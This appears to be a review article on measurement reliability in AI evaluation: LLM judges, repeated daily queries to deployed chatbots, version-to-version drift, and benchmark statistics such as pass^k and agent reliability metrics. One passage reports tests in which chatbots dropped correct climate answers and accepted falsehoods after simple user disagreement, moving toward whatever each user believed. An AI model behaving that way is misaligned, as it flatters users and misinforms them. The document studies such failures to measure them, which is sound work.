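Φ(λ), a version of the dependability coefficient for pass-or-fail decisions with a pass mark λ, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. Because it lies between 0 and 1, it can also be mistaken for a probability, in this case that of a correct decision. At four pass marks, the judge's decisions were correct 90 to 96 percent of the time, while Φ(λ) was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for the flawless verdicts, it was only 0.54 to 0.68.

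Zhu suggests calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts as well, printing the two side by side, and reporting the judge's errors directly. This judge accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines caused 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might prevent many errors. Testers who have no correct verdicts can vary the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change, though this won't show whether the judge is too lenient. All testers should also report unusable outputs, because counting them all as wrong would have raised the error rate in Zhu's study from 4.72 to 18.3 percent.

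Current judges can be very accurate when they have a correct answer to compare with. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten models 600 extremely difficult questions, each with the verified solution and another AI's answer, and asked them whether the AI's answer was right. Accuracy averaged 96.5 percent across 60 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning effort. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90 percent of the combinations agreed.

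Equally accurate judges made different kinds of mistakes. With minimal instructions, 81 percent of their errors were wrong answers they accepted, compared with 52 percent under the most detailed instructions. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to an organization that cares more about false promises to customers than about false alarms.

In the rating tasks, averaging three models' scores brought them 35 to 37 percent closer to human ratings. This is the opposite of what happened with the school lessons, presumably because these models erred in different directions. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, however, two judges that differed only in their model gave opposite verdicts 36.5 percent of the time. If a refund policy is just as ambiguous, the staff responsible for it have to decide what it means before any judge can score the assistant's answers.

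## Repeated observation of deployed systems across days and versions

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a model and controlled the conditions. A company that offers an assistant to its customers has less control. Its provider can change the model, the hidden instructions or the search tool at any time, and the company may find out only from the answers. It can detect such changes by repeatedly asking the same questions.

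Several groups have recently observed deployed AI systems repeatedly. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact questions leading chatbots every day and published its first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had consumer chatbots score US policies. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem thousands of times. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) tracked which brands appear in AI answers, and *Jagged competencies* (2026) tested text analysis for management research.

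| Study | Systems and questions | Schedule | Change in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Leading chatbots, 22 questions scored by hand | Daily for ten weeks in 2026 | Clear inconsistency in "a handful of cases" |
| Vasilyev | Five settings of Mistral, Gemini and Claude chatbots, 40 past policies and 15 possible reforms | Twice a day, September 13 to October 12, 2026 | Two same-day scores for a past policy had opposite signs in under 1% of cases (Claude) to almost 4% (Gemini) |
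| Tschisgale and Wulff | One GPT-4o version, one physics problem | Ten times every three hours, August 5 to October 31, 2025 | Daily and weekly swings of up to 14% of the scale, no lasting trend |
| *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* | 216 combinations of brand and question | Follow-ups after hours, 30 days and 52 days, to November 13, 2026 | 2.5% to 5.5% of steady patterns changed, none reversed |
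| *Jagged competencies* | ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, the same prompts on the same texts | Fifteen weeks | Significant differences in consistency among the three |

### Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday

The chatbots Full Fact tested answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. The recurring faults were giving outdated information and presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. One model stopped giving a coherent answer.

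Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and across different ways of asking, which combines two facets. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists, separates them into test-retest reliability, for the same prompts on separate occasions, and parallel-forms reliability, for equivalent prompts. Consistency over time can be a fault when the correct answer changes. After a benefit rate changes, for example, a chatbot that repeats last month's correct answer is wrong, so testers have to update their reference answers too.

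A chatbot can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday even if nothing changed overnight. Suppose random sampling gives it the right answer 80 percent of the time. The chance that one of two answers is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, whether the answers are a day or a second apart. Ten weeks with one answer a day would include about 22 switches between right and wrong. Someone who saw a switch just after an update might attribute it to the update.

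With one answer a day, the variance over time is the sum of two components:

**variance of daily answers = σ²(day) + σ²(run)**

Asking the same question twice a day lets us separate run variance from day variance. If nothing changes between the two calls, the answers differ only by chance, and half their average squared difference estimates σ²(run). The invented assistant had a σ²(run) of 0.40, so two same-day answers about refunds would have an average squared difference of 0.80. If answers from different days had a variance of 0.50, the remaining 0.10 would be due to the days.

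### What same-day repeats reveal

In Vasilyev's study, chatbots repeatedly scored each past policy from −5 for severe harm to +5 for great benefit. Two scores from the same chatbot on the same day differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points.

That increase probably wasn't due to news, since the policies were months or years old. Vasilyev put the policies in a new random order each day but used the same order for both runs that day, and thinks the order is the most likely cause. If every run had used a different order, the same-day gap would have included the effect of order, and any remaining increase would have been due to the day.

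Over the next 24 days, the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral. Different chatbots asked on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching chatbots generally changed a score more than waiting a month did. These are averages, and a quarter of the policies differed by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points after 25 days. Vasilyev started a new chat whenever a chatbot refused to answer or broke the required format, so the figures leave out that kind of inconsistency.

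The daily record also showed three changes that were barely visible, if at all, in the chat interface. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Both settings of Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Opus 5.5's release. Mistral's scores shifted mid-month, when its interface changed, and didn't shift back. A before-and-after test could easily have missed the two temporary changes.

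Back-to-back repeats can't reveal variation by time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff estimate that daily and weekly patterns explain about 20 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's scores on their physics problem. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending requests to a compressed model, but they did not test this.

The 20 percent applies to averages of ten answers. A single answer had a variance of 0.26² = 0.068, most of it chance. Averaging ten answers cuts the chance part to about 0.007 but does not reduce any effect of the hour if all ten share it. A fifth of 0.007 is 0.0014, about 2 percent of the variance of a single answer. A customer would hardly notice this, but a researcher who collected every answer on the same afternoon could get a precise average that was several points too high or too low.

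The brand study found much less change. In 183 of the 216 combinations, either all or none of twelve earlier answers had named the brand. By November 13, 178 of these still showed the same pattern, and none had reversed. Most of the change was in brands that appeared only some of the time. The project-management tool ClickUp, for example, fell from 69 to 59 percent of answers in three weeks. Repeated answers from one day can therefore be a good guide to the following weeks, at least for whether an answer names a brand. *Jagged competencies* also found that the models could behave deterministically and reliably when the task had specific, well-defined constraints.

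### The Dice Roll Method

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) also examines brand recommendations, using a protocol that applies generalizability theory to repeated questions. It compares asking the same question many times to rolling a die repeatedly to see whether it is fair. The protocol is part of a commercial product from a company Żatuchin is affiliated with, and the five studies the paper reanalyzes come from the same research group.

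The paper lists five sources of variance:

- the random choice of tokens
- the wording of the prompt
- the model
- the model version and the time
- interactions between these sources

For the reliability analysis, it describes a design with prompts (P) and runs, or iterations (I), crossed within models (M). The coefficient is

**G = σ²(P) / [σ²(P) + σ²(PI)/n(I) + σ²(PM)/n(M) + σ²(e)/(n(I) × n(M))]**

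where each n is the number of runs or models and e is the residual. This is a form of Eρ². It counts differences between prompts as signal, which makes sense if the prompts are different questions. But the list of sources defines the prompt component as variation between wordings with the same meaning, which an auditor would normally count as error.

The model that Żatuchin fitted is much simpler. It puts all the answers from one prompt on one model into a cell and estimates only two components:

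**G = σ²(cell) / [σ²(cell) + σ²(residual)/n]**

Here n is the number of runs, and the score is the logarithm of the number of brands in an answer plus 0.5. The cell component combines the effects of the prompt, the model and their interaction, so the analysis can show whether an audit needs more runs but not whether it needs more models, even though Żatuchin gives choosing between the two as a reason for using the theory. The analysis also has no separate terms for wording, version or time.

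Żatuchin estimates reliability mainly from a dataset of 250 questions, each put to three models five times each. The variance component for cells is 0.414 and the residual is 0.080, so G is 0.414 / 0.494 = 0.84 for one run and 0.96 for five. G for five runs is only 0.27 (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.52) when Gemini answers five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts.

Most of this contrast comes from the questions. The 250 questions cover different product categories, so the number of brands varies a lot from question to question. The five gift questions are nearly alike. If they had been pure paraphrases, the ideal result would have been no variance between them, and G would have been zero.

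Setting G to 0.8 and solving for n gives Żatuchin's rule for planning an audit, n = 4 × residual variance / cell variance. One run is enough for the 250 questions. For the gift question, the estimate of 0.27 implies about 54 runs, but given its interval, the number needed could be anywhere from about 19 to infinity. Żatuchin concludes that the number of runs to use can't be determined from these data.

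The gift dataset can't show change over time because all 150 answers, including those from two other models, date from February 15, 2026, and the files don't record the model versions. In a separate check on three independent collections of answers, the D-study predictions held in 37 of 39 cases. This supports the arithmetic for repeated runs, but not claims about wording or updates.

The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew this advice after finding that the figures behind it matched the output of a program that generated synthetic data. A scoring program also counted the letters "ey" inside other words as mentions of the accounting firm EY, so it found the firm in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. A corrected program found it in 437. Repeating the questions more often would not have exposed this error.

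### Conditions that a study holds constant

A hidden facet is a condition that never varies in a study, so its effect can't appear in the results as error. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the UN climate conference on November 16, 2026, shows how much such a condition can matter. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprint of a UN News article, describes the report's tests.

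The researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and some models accepted falsehoods, such as denying that climate change is mainly due to carbon dioxide. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement.

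Most of the repeated-question studies would miss this problem because they ask each question in a new conversation. Suppose an assistant's first answer is always correct, one customer in five objects to it, and the assistant switches to a wrong answer in half of those cases. One conversation in ten then ends with a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the variance of the final answers is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A test that stopped after the first reply would find a variance of zero, however often the testers repeated it.

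The errors also follow a pattern, since the assistant moves toward whatever each customer already believes. Two customers with opposite views could both leave thinking the company agrees with them. An organization may want its assistant to reconsider when a customer supplies a relevant fact, but "I don't think that's right" contains no new information about a refund policy.

Language is another common hidden facet. In the climate tests, models averaged 88.6 percent accuracy in English, 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili. An English-only test would not have revealed the ten-point gap between English and Swahili. The user's identity is also a hidden facet if every test message comes from an anonymous stranger. The challenges in which the user claimed expertise changed both the user's apparent identity and the conversation, so they can't isolate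 the effect of identity.

Many chatbots also search the web, so the documents they find are part of the conditions. In an earlier trial in 2026, Full Fact reporters asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims before and after publishing fact checks of those claims. The trial found 39 major errors in its first five months. Some models later gave corrected answers that cited the new articles, which is good evidence that the articles caused the change. Other errors remained, and when Grok's answers no longer contained one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, they contained a new one, that he was not the mayor. Without repeated answers from before publication, chance could explain the changes that came without a citation.

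The trial also held the access channel constant, and the companies objected to this. Full Fact used the APIs, the connections through which software sends requests to a model, instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI said this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Google's retest took place later, through a different channel and possibly on a different model, so it can't show which of these changes explains the different results.

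Date is a hidden facet when a study asks each question only once. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC News reporting between February 9 and 22, 2026. The best systems answered over 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports substantial differences between regions and acute fragility when prompts were imperfect. Because the questions were new each day, the study measures how well chatbots keep up with the news but can't show whether they would give the same answer to a question the next day.

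More runs won't reveal the effect of a hidden condition, just as they won't reveal the effect of a single judge. Testers have to include at least two levels of the condition, such as conversations with and without an objection.

### Successive versions on identical questions

The best-known early evidence of change between versions comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vasilyev, who reviews this research, notes that the models' behavior had changed substantially.

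A newer comparison, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), had successive versions of AI models score the same essays. The researchers had predicted that an update would make a model stricter or more lenient without changing how well it agreed with human raters. In fact, all five comparisons showed a change in strictness too large to attribute to chance, and four also showed a clear change in agreement:

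| Change of version | Change in agreement, 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Meta Llama | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement here. It is 1 for identical scores and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The first Sonnet update raised agreement, and the second lowered it by a larger amount. A school that had tested the first update and expected the second to bring another gain would have been wrong.

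An update can also introduce new mistakes while raising average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of questions the old version answered correctly. Suppose an old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and a new one gets 840. If the update fixed 100 answers and broke 60, the rate is 60 / 800 = 7.5 percent, even though accuracy rose by four percentage points. According to the paper's title, no universal signal predicts which answers will break, so an organization can't safely check only the answers that look likely to break.

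That study removed random sampling by always taking the most probable token. With a deployed assistant, some answers would flip even if the company compared the old version with itself. The company therefore needs repeated answers from the old version as a baseline and has to collect them before the provider withdraws that version.

Even a moderate change in one answer takes many repeats to detect. Suppose an update lowers the chance of a correct answer about refunds from 95 to 90 percent. With n independent answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n]. The five-point drop reaches twice this standard error when n is about 220. Combining many questions makes a general decline easier to detect, but the average can hide a change confined to one policy.

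### Why evidence about a version expires

Versions are harder to treat as a random facet than wordings are, because there are few of them and they come in a fixed order. Neighboring releases may be very similar while the first and last have little in common, but a single version component treats every pair alike. Measuring the change at each update, as the essay study did, is more informative, although three versions provide only two changes.

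After a provider withdraws a version, a company that saved its answers can score them again with a better judge, but it can't ask that version a new question or see how it would have responded to an objection. If the company tests only the versions still available, its sample also excludes those the provider chose to retire.

Past updates are therefore weak evidence about the next one. A company could use them to show that changes of a certain size have happened before. To predict the next change, it would also have to assume that the provider will keep training and releasing models in much the same way. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, the provider introduced a new search system.

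Keeping the same version name does not guarantee that the system stays the same, because a provider can alter the software around the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined the length of answers from 40 supposedly frozen models and judged only eight of them stable. Answers from one dated GPT-4 version became 4.0 percent shorter per month over 6.6 months, or about 23 percent in total. Those from Claude 3 Opus became 3.2 percent shorter per month.

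This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The analysis adjusted for the length of the prompt and whether it was in English, but people's questions may have changed in other ways. Answers from several models with downloadable weights also became shorter, even though a provider can't secretly retrain a fixed set of weights. The models' settings may have changed, or people may have started asking questions that needed shorter answers. Asking the same questions each time would have ruled out the second explanation.

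According to Vasilyev, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked twelve models the same questions almost daily and found both gradual and sudden changes in their answers. Some of the sudden changes matched known updates, while others were unexplained. Vasilyev also cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues in which the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude moved slightly to the right and became more hedged, often when a new version came out.

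A reliability figure could stay accurate for months, as the brand patterns suggest, or stop applying overnight without an announcement. The test date and version name help readers judge how old the evidence is, but only new answers to the same questions can show whether the figure is still accurate.

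## What benchmarks report and what they leave out

Most organizations choose a model from published benchmark scores, long before they have repeated answers from their own assistant. Those scores rarely come with figures for how much they change between runs, wordings and judges.

### What papers disclose

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand also checked what researchers disclose when they use an AI judge to compare systems. Five search queries, fixed in advance, returned 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, and he sampled 320 of them. Of the 312 he could code, 227 compared systems with an AI judge. The percentages below refer to those 227 papers.

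| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model was the judge | 91.2% |
| How many test questions there were | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Which version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| How the order of answers was controlled | 15.9% |

An AI model coded the papers at temperature zero. For each entry it had to quote the relevant passage or answer "not stated". A model from another family then coded the papers again, and a person coded 30 of them without seeing the AI's answers.

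The person and the first AI coder disagreed about one of the 30 papers when judging whether the researchers had repeated their evaluation. The person found a statement about repetition in 5 papers (16.7 percent) and the AI in 6 (20.0 percent). At those rates they would agree on 70 percent of papers by chance, since 1/6 × 1/5 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.70. They agreed on 96.7 percent, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.967 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.89. Kappa over all the entries was 0.73.

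The two AI coders agreed much less on this question, with a kappa of 0.47 and estimates of 15 and 29 percent. Anand trusts the first coder because the human checker agreed with it. That seems reasonable, but finding 5 papers out of 30 would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 7 to 34 percent. The human check is therefore better evidence of the quality of the coding than of the exact rate. The 19.8 percent figure is also generous, because it includes papers that repeated calls only to swap the order of two answers.

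Researchers may of course have repeated an evaluation without mentioning it. A reader still can't tell how large a difference between two systems has to be before it means anything. Anand calculates this as a minimum detectable difference:

**MDD = 1.96 × √(2 × σ²(δ))**

The relative error variance σ²(δ) is doubled because both systems' scores contain error. With one judge and the usual 80 questions of MT-Bench, the MDD is 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The audit found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 improvements were smaller than the MDD.

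That threshold comes from Anand's general-purpose scale and all nine of his judges, not just the six current ones. Using MT-Bench's instructions lowers the threshold slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 in a matched comparison with 30 questions. Some of the 17 improvements may well be real, but the published scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

### Error bars that count only reruns

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found that none separated the variance due to wording, temperature or interactions. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena published intervals that account for the choice of test items. SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, published no intervals.

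Other benchmarks publish intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. One is Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out 89 tasks through a computer's command line. The intervals on its leaderboard show a clear difference in 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools and run it step by step. When he also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A model's gain or loss from a particular harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

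An organization that uses only one harness can treat it as fixed and ignore the variation between harnesses. But it then needs scores from that harness, which a leaderboard may not have.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave names to the two kinds of claim in its report AI 800-3, published in February 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. In the terms of generalizability theory, questions are a fixed facet for the first and a random facet for the second. With Q questions and R runs of each, the error variances are:

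- benchmark accuracy: σ²(run) / (Q × R)
- generalized accuracy: σ²(question) / Q + σ²(run) / (Q × R)

Suppose one model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, with a standard error of zero. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.16 / 100), or 4 points, and more runs won't reduce it. A second model gets every question right 80 percent of the time. Its benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy both have a standard error of 4 points after one run and 1.8 points after five. An interval from reruns alone would be right for the second model but would have zero width for the first.

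NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Intervals based on the usual standard error were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

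The report's own method is a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model says that

**log[P / (1 − P)] = capability of the AI model + easiness of the question**

where P is the probability of a right answer and the easiness values are random draws from a bell curve. On GPQA-Diamond this method gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, though evaluators can check some of them. The method also estimates how hard each question is. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned had little to do with how hard the models found the questions.

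The mixed model also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. A set of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question than results on the logic task, but varied less when the same question was repeated. The errors on the table task are therefore more like those of the first invented model, and the errors on the logic task more like those of the second, a difference the averages don't show.

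If each question appears in only one wording, the effect of that wording counts as part of the question's difficulty, an example of Brennan's "problem of one".

### Why a saturated benchmark cannot separate strong models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It may still have a high reliability coefficient, because the coefficient describes the whole group of models tested, and scores on any benchmark will separate very weak models from very strong ones.

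The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability, θ, measured in log-odds:

**ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / [I(θ) × σ²(model)]**

Here σ²(model) is the variance of ability among the models. I(θ) is the information in the test, the sum of P × (1 − P) over all questions, so a question that a model is sure to get right adds nothing. The next table applies the formula to an invented test of 100 equally hard questions, with an ability variance of 1.

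| Chance of getting each question right | Information | Reliability at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.89 |
| 98% | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.99 | about 0 |

Suppose one model's odds of a right answer are twice another's. In the middle of the scale, this could mean 67 percent accuracy against 50 percent. The expected difference on 100 questions is 17 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the test would usually rank the two models correctly. Near the top, it could mean 99 percent against 98 percent. The expected difference is then 1 point, with a standard error of 1.7, so the ranking is not much better than a guess.

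Narrowing the group of models has a similar effect on tests with AI judges. On a set of questions that Anand had chosen because they separated systems well, differences between systems accounted for 16.6 percent of the variance in scores, but only 1.9 percent among ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the share fell only from 19.2 to 15.7 percent. Anand estimates that a single judge would put two neighbors in the true top ten in the wrong order 45 to 49 percent of the time, and that three judges would hardly do better.

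Benchmark designers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions. They can also keep the easy questions, ask each one several times, and give credit only if every answer is right.

### pass^k and what an average hides

This stricter score is usually called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The τ-bench paper used it in 2024. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, and its attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of p to the power k over all tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6 percent and a pass^8 of 0.4 percent. The pass@8 figure suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but not a customer who gets only one answer.

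Three agents can have the same average success rate of 90 percent and very different values of pass^8:

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass^2 | pass^8 | Share of variance between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 81% | 43% | 0% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 82% | 58% | 11% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

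If eight customers bring the same request to the first agent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one gets a wrong result. The second agent does better overall because it never fails half of its tasks, but on the other half, all eight attempts succeed only 17 percent of the time. The third agent is perfectly predictable, so its owners could find the tasks it always fails and send them to a person. This is much harder for the first agent because it could fail on any task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for reporting both the average result and how results vary between runs of each task.

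The last column follows from the two before it. For any set of success rates, the average of p² equals the square of the average plus the variance of p, so

**σ²(task) = pass^2 − (pass^1)²**

where pass^1 is the ordinary average. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong result is pass^1 × (1 − pass^1), or 0.09 for all three agents. For the second agent, σ²(task) is 0.82 − 0.81 = 0.01, which is 11 percent of 0.09. A benchmark that publishes pass^1 and pass^2 has therefore published enough for a small G study with tasks as the object of measurement, even if it never mentions the theory.

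### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around pass^k and released it on November 24, 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It has 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill with different names, a different order of clauses or a changed picture (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*).

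Each model answers every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the estimate of pass^4 for that prompt is the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no wrong one:

**pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)**

There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four answers from six. A prompt with six right answers scores 100 percent, five give 5/15 = 33 percent, four give 1/15 = 7 percent, and three or fewer give zero. (Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead would give 48 percent, and that method overestimates pass^4 on average.) The score for a family, called family pass^4, is the product of its four prompts' scores. It estimates the chance that sixteen answers, four to each prompt, are all right. One wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 100 to 33 percent.

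Of the 18 models in the main comparison, these five show the range:

| Model | Single-try accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

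GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score, 92.4 percent, but this score doesn't measure how often the model changes its answer. Most of the missing 7.6 points come from prompts that it gets wrong every time. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are nearly equal, so it hardly ever gets a prompt right on one try and wrong on the next. If its errors had been spread evenly over all prompts and runs, its family pass^4 would have been only 0.978 to the power 16, or 70 percent. Flash-Lite has a gap of 31 points between pass@4 and pass^4, so much of its shortfall does come from inconsistency. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never answered correctly, and half from prompts that it answered correctly on some runs.

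The stricter score, family pass^4, separates the leading models more clearly than single-try accuracy does, but by less than the raw gaps suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon is 2.2 points behind Astra in single-try accuracy and 11.9 points behind in family pass^4. The second gap is more than five times as large, but its margins of error are also three to four times as large.

The results on variants are more useful to anyone who has tested an assistant with one version of each question. For each of the top 12 models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families where the model gave any wrong answer, it made errors on only one of the four prompts and got the other three right all six times. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The variants are not paraphrases, and the right answer can change from one to the next, so the test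 measures whether a skill carries over to a similar question, not whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

The questions are also a deliberately biased sample. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several leading models had failed it in earlier trials, and a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. The 92.4 percent therefore does not apply to simple questions in general. It is also a poor guide to a text-only assistant, because about 73 percent of the wrong answers were visual perception errors. On families without pictures, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent.

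More reasoning before the answer often helped. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high lifted its family pass^4 from 63.1 to 80.5 percent. The score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks but hardly changed on vision tasks. An organization that sets its assistant to low effort to save money can't assume that scores measured at the highest setting apply to its assistant.

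One AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared every answer with a reference. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3 percent of them as possibly acceptable. That review covered only rejected answers, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent.

### Twelve metrics for agents

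pass^k mixes two properties, since an agent can lose points by being inconsistent or by being consistently wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton researchers took their categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and cite the New York City chatbot among the failures that prompted the work. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

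| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher for successes than for failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
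| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; how severe the violations are |

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The three invented agents with 90 percent success would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.00. With only five runs per task, as in the study, the estimates are somewhat too high, and the first agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

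The overall score averages the first three groups. Safety stays outside it, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic actions.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The later conference version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Between the two versions, readers found a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Including the faulty tasks made the agents look much more overconfident than they were, because an agent that is rightly sure of its answer appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

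Reliability improved only a little over those 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcomes still varied between runs at temperature zero, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many lost accuracy when an instruction was reworded. Stated confidence matched success rates better in recent models, though on GAIA it predicted which tasks would fail no better than before. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

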